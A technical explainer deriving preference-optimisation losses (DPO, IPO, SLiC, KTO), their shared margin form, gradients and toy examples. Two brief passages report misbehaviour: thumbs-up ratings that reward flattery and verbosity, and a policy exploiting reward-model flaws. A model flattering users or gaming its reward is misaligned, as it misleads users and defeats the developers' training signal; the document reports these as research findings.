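# How DPO, IPO, KTO and SLiC relate, and when they are equivalent to game-theoretic updates

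## Preference data, policies and the regularised objective

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), identity preference optimisation (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) are loss functions for fine-tuning a language model on judgements of its answers. Researchers proposed them in 2023 and 2024 as substitutes for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that need less computation. In RLHF, developers first use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which scores each answer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This pipeline keeps four networks in memory at once (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*), and it needs fresh answers at every gradient step. The newer losses need no reward model and work directly on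 the probabilities that the language model assigns to the judged answers. DPO, IPO and SLiC are close variants of one formula, while KTO uses a different kind of label. If the training answers come from the right source, a gradient step on the IPO loss is also a step of a known algorithm for a two-player game in which each player tries to produce the answer that raters prefer.

### Responses, policies and labels

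A language model receives a prompt x and produces a response y, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). It draws the tokens one at a time, and the probability of the whole response, π(y | x), is the product of their probabilities. The distribution π over responses is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the theory applies to each prompt separately, so the formulas below omit x, as in π(y).

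The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The data policy μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. The two policies are the same in the standard pipeline described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), where the developer samples responses from π_ref and asks people to label them. But developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset, whose responses came from some other model. When that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute reference policy on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between μ and π_ref.

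Preference labels can be pairwise or single-response. For a pairwise label, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one; y_w stands for the winner and y_l for the loser. For a single-response label, a rater marks one response as desirable or undesirable, as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss for single-response labels, which they argue are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons. A developer can always split a comparison into one desirable and one undesirable example, but turning single-response labels into comparisons is harder because each labelled response comes without a second response to the same prompt.

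Thumbs ratings also reflect things other than quality. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. Models trained to predict thumbs-up from such data favour verbose answers over clarifying questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the ratings reward flattery too.

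### The preference function and the Bradley-Terry model

Raters disagree, so the theory treats preference as a probability. The preference function p(y ≻ y') is the probability that response y is preferred to y'. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, where IPO first appeared, put the randomness in the choice of rater. On that reading p(y ≻ y') = 0.8 means that four people in five would pick y, and a label in the dataset is the verdict of one person from that population. One of the two responses has to win, so

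p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1,

and a response has probability 1/2 against itself. It is also useful to average over opponents: p(y ≻ μ) is the probability that y beats a response drawn at random from μ, or its win rate against μ.

RLHF and DPO add an assumption about the shape of p. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response has a scalar reward r(y) and that

p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

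Here σ is the logistic function. Chess ratings use the same idea, with a player's Elo score in place of the reward. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them.

The model implies that preferences are transitive. If most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then r(A) > r(B) > r(C), so most raters must prefer A to C. The model also determines the size of that majority, because the odds multiply. If the odds are four to one for A over B and four to one for B over C, they must be sixteen to one for A over C, a probability of about 0.94.

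Real populations can break this rule even when every member is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three raters. One ranks the responses C, A, B from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, and no set of rewards can reproduce it. A developer can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to such data, but the paper proves that whenever the model cannot match the preferences exactly, the fitted rewards depend on which policy supplied the comparisons. The best fit reproduces each response's win rate against that policy but gets at least some of the pairwise preferences wrong.

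### The objective and its optimum

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that π_ref would rarely give. The temperature β > 0, written τ in several Google DeepMind papers, sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest score. Rafailov and colleagues want to avoid that because a reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because a good assistant should keep some variety in its answers.

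This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Written out as a sum over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) be its sum, and define

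π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Replacing the denominator by Z π⋆(y) and splitting the logarithm gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two arguments are the same distribution. The unique optimum is therefore π⋆, so the best policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to one. As β grows, the policy approaches π_ref. As β shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward responses that π_ref can produce. The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a neural network with finitely many parameters may not be able to represent the optimal one.

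The formula is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. The step that led to DPO was to read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The term with Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only differences between rewards. The remaining term, β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), is the policy's implicit reward. Every policy has one, even if nobody trained a reward model. It is high for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference policy, and low for those that are less likely. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can represent every Bradley-Terry reward function, up to a shift that affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

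For a labelled pair, the quantity that matters is then the log-ratio margin, which Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write as ρ:

ρ = log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)).

The difference in implicit reward between winner and loser is βρ, so the Bradley-Terry probability that the winner is preferred is σ(βρ). At the start of training π equals π_ref, so ρ is zero for every pair. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, ρ rises to log 4, or about 1.39. Because ρ depends only on relative change, it also rises when both probabilities fall, provided the loser's falls by a larger factor.

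### Offline and online training

Training is offline when the dataset is complete before training starts, so the data policy μ stays fixed while π moves away from it. In online training, the current policy π keeps generating new responses, and a rater, usually another model, labels them as they arrive. The data policy is then π itself. Some cases fall in between, such as training on responses from a slightly older snapshot of the policy, which Wang and colleagues still count as on-policy.

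The practical argument for online data is that it can cover responses missing from a fixed dataset. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that a policy can have a low loss on a fixed dataset and still be bad, because it favours responses that the dataset does not contain. Fresh samples from the policy let a rater judge those responses. However, online data costs more to collect, and not every developer has a rater or a preference model available.

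Online training also complicates the gradient, because the loss now depends on the policy both through the probabilities in the formula and through the responses on which it is evaluated. With a stop-gradient, which Calandriello and colleagues write as SG[π], the responses still come from the current policy, but the derivative treats their distribution as constant.

Model reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly use these losses as one stage among several, and the usual choice is DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For its reasoning models, a large Qwen model wrote each preferred response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response, with no human judging the pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses one of those datasets. DPO lowered benchmark accuracy there until the developers switched off the mechanisms that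 spread work evenly across the model's specialised subnetworks. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) places DPO directly after SFT, and *Thomson* (2026) uses two DPO stages as a preparation for reinforcement learning that takes little compute. Online DPO appears in *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) and in *Ministral 3* (2026), where it comes last, after reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring the samples. *Bathys* (2026), on agents that search for information, compares KTO with DPO on the same pool of feedback and adopts KTO as the stronger and more stable starting point for online reinforcement learning. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini through the DPO service that OpenAI offers to customers.

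### Two small examples

Two toy problems make it possible to compare the losses by hand. In both, the reference policy is uniform.

The pair example has two responses, A and B, with p(A ≻ B) = 0.8 and π_ref(A) = π_ref(B) = 1/2. Any preference between just two responses fits the Bradley-Terry model, provided neither wins every time. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds, r(A) − r(B) = log 4, so the optimum of the regularised objective has π(A) / π(B) = 4^(1/β). At β = 1 the policy gives A with probability 0.8, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. At β = 0.5 the probability is 16/17, or about 0.94, and at β = 0.1 the odds are more than a million to one. A small β can therefore turn a moderate majority among raters into near-certainty in the policy, even when the data are perfect and the preference model is correct.

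The cycle example has three responses, A, B and C, with

p(A ≻ B) = p(B ≻ C) = p(C ≻ A) = 0.8

and a reference probability of 1/3 for each. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds around any closed loop multiply to one, because each reward enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Here they multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so no rewards fit. Against a response drawn uniformly from the three, each has a win rate of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 1/2, and on average none is better than the others.

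Consistent raters who disagree with each other can produce a cycle, as in Munos and colleagues' example, but not one this strong. Any single ranking of three responses satisfies at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Across a population of consistent raters, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.4. Some raters must contradict themselves, perhaps by judging accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next.

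## DPO, IPO and SLiC as one loss on a log-ratio margin

To train a reward model for RLHF, a developer looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of one label is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), so the developer minimises the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

Rafailov and colleagues keep this loss and put the policy's implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores. The difference becomes βρ, and the DPO loss for one pair is

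L_DPO = −log σ(βρ) = log(1 + e^(−βρ)).

Evaluating the loss requires four log-probabilities, for the winner and the loser under π and under π_ref, and no sampling. The loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. The loss falls only to 0.63, because with that β a margin of 1.39 gives a preference probability of 0.53. With a small β, the policy has to move a long way from the reference policy before the loss gets low.

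### IPO as regression to a fixed margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues released IPO in October 2023, five months after DPO, to avoid relying on the Bradley-Terry model. Their objective has the usual KL penalty, but the reward of a response is its win rate against the data policy, p(y ≻ μ). With this reward, the formula for the optimal policy gives a log-ratio margin between any two responses y and y' of

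(p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)) / β.

A developer has labels and does not know the win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore use each label as a noisy substitute: they regress the margin of y over y' towards 1/β if y won and towards 0 if it lost. Every comparison enters twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the margin is ρ and the target is 1/β. With the loser first, the margin is −ρ and the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

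½ [(ρ − 1/β)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is constant, so the IPO loss for one pair is

L_IPO = (ρ − 1/(2β))².

If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, the noise averages out over a large dataset and the loss has its minimum at the correct margins.

IPO sets the same target log-ratio margin for every labelled pair, however narrowly the winner was preferred. At β = 1 the target is 0.5, so the odds of the winner over the loser should be 1.65 times what they were under the reference policy. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 and the factor is about 148.

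The target is a change relative to the reference policy, so a policy can meet it and still give the loser a higher probability than the winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this for IPO. If the loser was more than e^(1/(2β)) times as likely as the winner under π_ref, it remains more likely under a policy with zero loss on that pair. At β = 1, this happens if the loser was twice as likely as the winner under π_ref.

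### Two different losses called SLiC

 SLiC comes from work on text generation, where researchers wanted a model's probabilities to follow the quality of its outputs. The earliest version ranked outputs by their similarity to a human-written text. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced that ranking with human preferences and trained on the loss

max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_target).

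The first term is a hinge loss, which is positive until the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by the margin δ, and zero after that. The second term is ordinary supervised learning on a target text, either a human-written summary or the best-ranked of the model's own samples. It keeps the model near its starting point, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. But neither term uses the reference policy, so training doesn't require a second copy of the weights in memory.

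Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, noticed that the hinge is the loss of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, while DPO's loss is that of logistic regression. To make the two comparable they divided each probability by its value under the reference policy, and they dropped the supervised term because it brought no significant improvement. In the notation used here, the result is

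L_hinge = max(0, 1 − βρ).

Later papers often call this normalised hinge loss SLiC, although it differs from the original whenever the reference policy favours one response. Suppose the loser is 100 times as likely as the winner under π_ref, with δ = 1 and β = 1. The original hinge reaches zero only when the winner is e times as likely as the loser, at ρ ≈ 5.6. The normalised hinge reaches zero at ρ = 1, when the loser is still about 37 times as likely as the winner. If the reference policy favours the winner by 100 to one, the original hinge gives no gradient, while the normalised hinge still raises the winner's odds by a factor of e.

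In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding the reference policy often mattered more than the choice between hinge and logistic loss. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on pairs from a fixed human-labelled dataset of Reddit summaries, and a larger language model compared its summaries with human-written ones. The model won 60.5% of comparisons when trained with the unnormalised hinge loss, which omits the reference policy, 66.6% with the normalised hinge loss and 67.7% with the logistic loss. When the training pairs were sampled from the SFT model instead, the win rates were much closer, at 67.3%, 68.5% and 69.0%. Two reward models trained on the human labels gave the unnormalised hinge the highest scores in both settings, which Liu and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the policy was exploiting flaws in the reward model. Human raters did not clearly favour either of the two normalised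 losses.

### Generalised preference optimisation

When SLiC's hinge loss includes the reference policy, the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses are all functions of the scaled margin βρ. Tang and colleagues generalised this to generalised preference optimisation (GPO), which minimises the average of f(βρ) over the dataset for a chosen convex function f. A logistic f gives DPO, a squared f gives IPO and a hinge f gives the normalised SLiC.

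The loss comes from binary classification. Given two responses, y₁ and y₂, the label is +1 if the rater preferred y₁ and −1 otherwise, and the sign of the classifier's output is its guess. The natural measure of error is the share of wrong guesses, but it has no useful gradient because it does not change when the output moves slightly. Statisticians therefore minimise a convex function f of the product of the label and the output. If the output is the difference between the two responses' rewards, this is a loss for training a reward model, and replacing those rewards with implicit ones gives f(βρ).

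Tang and colleagues also require f'(0) < 0, meaning that the loss must fall as the margin rises from zero. A short calculation shows why. If a fraction p of raters prefers y₁ and the classifier's output is u, the expected loss is

p f(u) + (1 − p) f(−u),

and its slope at u = 0 is (2p − 1) f'(0). When most raters prefer y₁ the slope is negative, so by convexity any minimum lies at a positive u, and the classifier sides with the majority.

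This guarantee applies to a classifier that can output any number for any pair, but differences between rewards are more restricted. In the cycle example from the previous section, no choice of rewards gives all three differences the correct sign, whatever f is.

The condition also does not ensure that a minimum exists. The function f(u) = −u is convex and has a negative slope at zero, but with p = 0.8 the expected loss is −0.6u, which falls without limit as u increases.

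Theorem 1 of the GPO paper connects the whole family to RLHF. Minimising f(βρ) directly gives the same policy as training a reward model with the loss f(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) and then finding the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective for that reward. The proof pairs each reward function r with its optimal policy π. The reward difference between winner and loser then equals βρ, so the two losses have the same value on every example, and if r minimises one, π minimises the other. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already proved the logistic case without assuming that preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

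With this theorem, a developer can use any classification loss for preference training without a new derivation. But the theorem compares only exact minimisers, and the reward model must use the same f and the same data as the policy. For example, IPO matches RLHF with a reward model trained by squared error, whereas the usual RLHF reward model uses the logistic loss. The theorem does not cover the supervised term of the original SLiC or the policies that training reaches before the minimum.

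### A factor of two in the temperature

Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (βρ − 1)², which looks like IPO but has a different target. For any constant c,

(cρ − 1)² = c² (ρ − 1/c)².

The target margin is 1/c in the GPO formula and 1/(2β) in IPO, so the two agree when c = 2β. A GPO temperature of 1 therefore corresponds to an IPO temperature of 0.5. A developer who copies β = 0.1 from an IPO experiment into the GPO formula doubles the target margin from 5 to 10, which raises the intended change in odds from a factor of 148 to about 22,000.

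The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives a third form, (βρ − 1/2)². This equals β²(ρ − 1/(2β))², so it has the same target as IPO at the same β, and only the size of the gradient differs. At β = 0.1 the gradient is a hundred times smaller than IPO's, which matters when choosing the learning rate for plain gradient descent.

### How strongly each loss pushes

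For one labelled pair, a gradient step with step size η changes the model's parameters by

η β · (−f'(βρ)) · (∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)).

The last bracket is the direction that raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's, and it is the same for every loss in the family. The losses differ in the factor −f'(βρ), which sets the size of the update. In the table, u is the scaled margin, which is βρ for DPO and the normalised hinge, and 2βρ for IPO at its own temperature.

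| Loss | f(u) | Push at u = 0 | Push at u = 1 | Push at u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1)² | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Hinge (normalised SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | kink: push drops from 1 to 0 | 0 |

DPO's push is σ(−βρ), the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong outcome. It is larger for pairs that the policy orders wrongly, approaching 1, and very small for pairs that it orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate. In that version the push is constant, which corresponds to f(u) = −u, whose expected loss has no minimum.

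The gradient of DPO's logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so if one response wins every comparison in the dataset, DPO keeps widening the margin for as long as training lasts. IPO's squared loss has zero gradient at its target margin and reduces the margin beyond it. At u = 3, for example, a gradient step makes the winner less likely relative to the loser, even though the policy already had the order right. Once a pair passes the threshold of SLiC's hinge loss, it contributes no gradient, so its own loss does not pull it back if training on other examples widens its margin further.

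The losses also respond very differently to wrong labels. Suppose the policy strongly favours the response labelled as the loser, so that u = −3. The gradient with respect to u then has magnitude 0.95 under the logistic loss, 1 under the hinge and 8 under the squared loss. One mistaken label can therefore outweigh several ordinary pairs in an IPO gradient.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that the logistic loss keeps pushing the margin up, using three responses and a dataset of three comparisons in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put nearly all probability on A at every temperature β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with six losses at β = 1. The policy collapsed onto A under the three losses that never stop pushing the margin up, including the logistic loss. It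 stayed some distance from that extreme under the squared loss, the hinge loss and a truncated squared loss.

These differences shrink on real text, where few responses are preferred every time. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with the same six losses and scored them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The losses had similar best win rates, reached at similar KL divergences from the starting model. The best temperature β was about 1 for the two squared losses (0.5 in IPO's own notation) and mostly around 10 for the others. Comparing DPO and IPO at one shared β is therefore a poor way to tell which loss is better.

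### Wider families

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) relaxes GPO in two ways. It lets f be quasi-convex, which allows any curve with a single valley, including one that only falls, and it replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) with any increasing function m of that ratio. The looser condition on f admits the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^u)², which is one of the six losses in Tang and colleagues' experiments but doesn't meet their own definition of GPO. That definition requires f to be convex, and a convex function on the whole line cannot be bounded above unless it is constant, whereas the Savage loss stays between 0 and 1.

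The function m makes room for penalties other than KL. An f-divergence measures the distance between two policies as the average, over responses from π_ref, of g(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where g is a convex function. If such a penalty replaces KL in the RLHF objective, setting the derivative to zero gives

r(y) = β g'(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant,

as long as every response keeps some probability. The constant cancels within a pair, just as log Z did, so the derivation of DPO goes through with m = g'. KL is the case g(t) = t log t. With g(t) = (t − 1)²/2 instead, a response needs a reward advantage of 999β to become a thousand times as likely, compared with a response whose probability stays the same. Under KL it needs only 6.9β. A developer can thus choose a penalty that resists large changes much more strongly and still train without a reward model.

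Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on every loss in their family. Suppose the reference policy is already optimal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild assumptions, any minimiser that improves on the reference policy for the poor prompts must do worse than it on the good ones. This happens because ρ is zero whenever π equals π_ref, whatever the raters prefer, and the loss can nearly always fall further from there. In the pair example, suppose π_ref already gives A with probability 0.8, the share of raters who prefer it. DPO at β = 1 multiplies the odds of A by four, which raises the probability to 0.94.

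Exact RLHF would do the same, because its optimal policy also multiplies the reference probabilities by a function of the reward. The result is a reason to doubt the KL-regularised objective when the aim is to match the spread of human preferences, but it does not show that DPO optimises that objective badly.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DPO Unchained* that f need not be convex. They work with proper losses, under which a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting the true probability. Such a loss has two penalty functions, one for each outcome. Their main theorem is that for any strictly decreasing f and any strictly increasing function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities, there is a strictly proper loss in which f is the penalty for one of the outcomes. Bradley-Terry is then one choice model among many, and some of the others allow raters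 to decline to choose. The framework also covers two common additions to DPO, a fixed margin inside the loss and a correction for response length.

The theorem does not guarantee that minimising a loss recovers the raters' true preference, because training on winners and losers uses only one of the loss's two penalty functions. For example, the exponential loss f(u) = e^(−u) fits the theorem. With the Bradley-Terry model and p(A ≻ B) = 0.8, the expected loss 0.8e^(−u) + 0.2e^u has its minimum at u = log 2, which corresponds to a probability of 2/3 rather than 0.8. DPO does recover the true preference, because its two penalty functions are mirror images of each other.

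Requiring f to be strictly decreasing also rules out the rising half of IPO's parabola, which penalises large correct margins. Zhou and colleagues regard such a penalty as a known source of trouble in classification, while Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues rely on it to keep the policy near the reference. They differ because a very large margin is a confident correct answer for a classifier, but for a language model it is also a large departure from π_ref.

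There is still little experimental evidence for non-convex losses. Zhou and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with a non-convex loss at three settings. Averaged over two runs, these models won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons against the exponential loss. The experiment did not include DPO's logistic loss.

Each of these families includes losses that the others exclude. Hu and colleagues' family covers IPO and the f-divergence versions of DPO, which fall outside Zhou and colleagues' framework, but that framework allows penalties that depend on the probabilities of several responses at once. All of the families take a winning and a losing response as input, so none covers KTO, which labels responses individually.

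## KTO, a loss on single responses

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, so the loss can't use a log-ratio margin between two responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead judged each response against a standard taken from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles.

In prospect theory, people value an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z₀, such as the money they had before the bet:

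v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and v(z) = −λ (z₀ − z)^α for losses.

In experiments with monetary gambles, the median values were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. An α below 1 means that each further dollar counts for less, and a λ above 1 means that losses weigh more than equal gains. A bet that wins $100 with probability 0.8 and loses $100 otherwise has an expected value of $60, but someone with the median parameters would value it about as much as a certain $30. KTO leaves out prospect theory's claim that people also misjudge probabilities.

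### The loss and its reference point

KTO replaces dollars with the implicit reward, R(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). The loss for one response is

- λ_D [1 − σ(R(y) − βz₀)] if the label is desirable,
- λ_U [1 − σ(βz₀ − R(y))] if the label is undesirable.

KTO uses the logistic function σ in place of the power function, because the power function made training numerically unstable. The logistic function flattens out on both sides of the reference point, and a larger β makes it flatten closer to that point.

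The reference point z₀ is KL(π ‖ π_ref), so βz₀ is the average implicit reward of the responses that the policy currently gives. This reflects the idea that people judge a response against everything else the model might have produced. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this discourages crude changes, because if the policy bluntly raises the probability of a desirable response, the KL divergence rises too and the loss does not fall. The pair example shows this. As the probability of A approaches 1, its log-ratio and z₀ both approach log 2, and the loss on a desirable A returns to its starting value of λ_D/2. However, training applies a stop-gradient to z₀, so the reference point changes the size of a step on a given example but not its direction, which depends only on the label.

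Computing z₀ exactly would require fresh samples from the policy, which are slow to generate. KTO instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. All examples in the batch share this estimate. Using each prompt's own response would be a poor choice because people often selected those responses for being unusually good or bad. The estimate is biased, and it soon falls close to zero when a developer has just run SFT on the same desirable responses. In that case, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting z₀ to zero to save computation.

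The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the loss-aversion coefficient λ, and both are 1 by default. They are mainly used to correct for unequal amounts of data. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, the recommended range for λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) is 1 to 1.5. If there is one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U is 1, this gives a λ_D between 10 and 15. A lower ratio may suit tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters most, such as preventing toxic language. The weight depends on the example's label, not on the sign of R(y) − βz₀, so a desirable response below the reference point still has weight λ_D. This differs from prospect theory, where the weight depends on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss.

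### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a class that they call human-aware losses. Let r(y) = l(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), where l(y) is a positive normalising factor, and let Q be a distribution over responses that supplies the reference point. A loss is human-aware if it equals the average over the dataset of

a · v(r(y) − E_Q[r(y')]),

plus a constant that depends only on the dataset. Here v is a function that never decreases and a is a non-zero number, and both may differ between examples. Only Q may depend on π or π_ref.

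When π equals π_ref, every r(y) is zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value for every such policy. The original SLiC loss lacks this property because its terms use the policy's probabilities without dividing by the reference's. DPO meets the definition with l = β, v = log σ, a = −1 and a Q that puts all the weight on the losing response. The normalised hinge also meets it, with v(z) = min(0, z − 1).

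Whether IPO satisfies the definition depends on how comparisons are counted. If each comparison is one example with the loser as its reference point, IPO does not satisfy it, because its loss is a parabola that falls and then rises. But a comparison can also count as two examples, with the winner judged against the loser and the loser against the winner. The falling half of the parabola then applies to the first example and the rising half to the second, and each half satisfies the definition.

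The class of human-aware losses is so broad that it predicts little by itself, and there is little evidence that it is useful. In tests on models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, two human-aware methods matched or beat two others, one of which was SLiC, but the gap was significant only at 13 billion parameters or more. One of the human-aware methods was an offline version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of +1 for every winner and −1 for every loser. It did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which encouraged Ethayarajh and colleagues to try a loss that needs only binary labels.

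### The pairwise loss closest to KTO

KTO can be turned into a pairwise loss by changing its reference point. Take a labelled pair, set both weights to 1, and judge each response against the other. In the winner's term R(y_l) replaces βz₀, and in the loser's term R(y_w) does. Both terms become

1 − σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)) = σ(−βρ),

so together they add up to 2σ(−βρ). If the reference points keep their stop-gradient, the gradient is half as large and points the same way.

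This is the sigmoid loss, f(u) = 1/(1 + e^u), applied to the scaled margin. It isn't convex, so it falls outside GPO, but the wider families of Hu and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues include it. Its push is 0.25 at u = 0 and drops to 0.05 at u = 3 and u = −3. The sigmoid loss therefore pushes very little on pairs that the policy orders badly wrong, whereas DPO pushes hardest on them.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this loss directly. Since f(u) + f(−u) = 1, flipping a random fraction ε of the labels changes the expected loss to (1 − 2ε) times its old value plus ε, so the best policy stays the same when ε is below one half. However, the loss preserves only the ranking of responses, not the size of their reward differences. Three-billion-parameter Llama models trained on the UltraFeedback dataset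 won 63.3% of comparisons with reference responses when trained with the sigmoid loss and 60.3% with DPO. With 40% of the labels flipped, they won 60.7% and 55.5%. Both losses used β = 0.1, a temperature that may suit one better than the other and so explain part of the gap.

Unlike the sigmoid loss, KTO has a reference point, z₀, shared by many responses. A pairwise loss pushes the winner's log-probability up as strongly as it pushes the loser's down. In KTO, the strength of each push depends on how far that response's implicit reward is from z₀. If the winner's implicit reward is at z₀ and the loser's is 3 below it, the push on the winner is more than five times as large as the push on the loser.

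### The policy that KTO asks for

Raters often disagree about a single response. Suppose they mark it desirable with probability q, and hold z₀ fixed. Writing s for σ(R(y) − βz₀), the expected loss is

λ_D q (1 − s) + λ_U (1 − q) s = λ_D q − [λ_D q − λ_U (1 − q)] s.

This is linear in s, so its minimum is at one end of the range of s. Training keeps pushing the response up if λ_D q exceeds λ_U (1 − q), and down if it is smaller. With equal weights, the threshold is q = 1/2. Training therefore pushes up both a response that 51% of raters like and one that 99% like, though at the same s the gradient for the second is 49 times as large. Setting λ_D = 2 and λ_U = 1 lowers the threshold to 1/3.

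Because probabilities sum to one, giving more to one response means taking some from others. Moving probability from a response below the threshold to one above it always lowers the loss. The exact minimiser for a fixed z₀ therefore gives no probability to responses below the threshold, as long as at least one lies above it. When β is less than 1, it spreads the probability over all the responses above the threshold. If the data come from π_ref, two of these responses with the same q keep their reference proportions, and one with a higher q gets a larger share relative to its reference probability.

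When a developer splits comparisons into single labels, q is the response's win rate against the data policy. In the pair example, A is labeled desirable 80% of the time and B 20%. KTO with equal weights gives A all the probability at every β, while DPO at β = 1 gives it 0.8. In the cycle example, every response has a win rate of one half, so the expected gradient is zero and the policy stays at the reference. Real training usually ends well short of these limits because the gradient shrinks as s approaches 0 or 1.

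*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets alignment losses as estimates of the distance between the distributions of preferred and less-preferred responses. For KTO this distance is the total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Because the loss is linear in s, with equal weights and equal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels it is lowest when s is 1 wherever desirable responses are more common and 0 elsewhere. The average s on desirable responses minus the average on undesirable ones is then the total variation.

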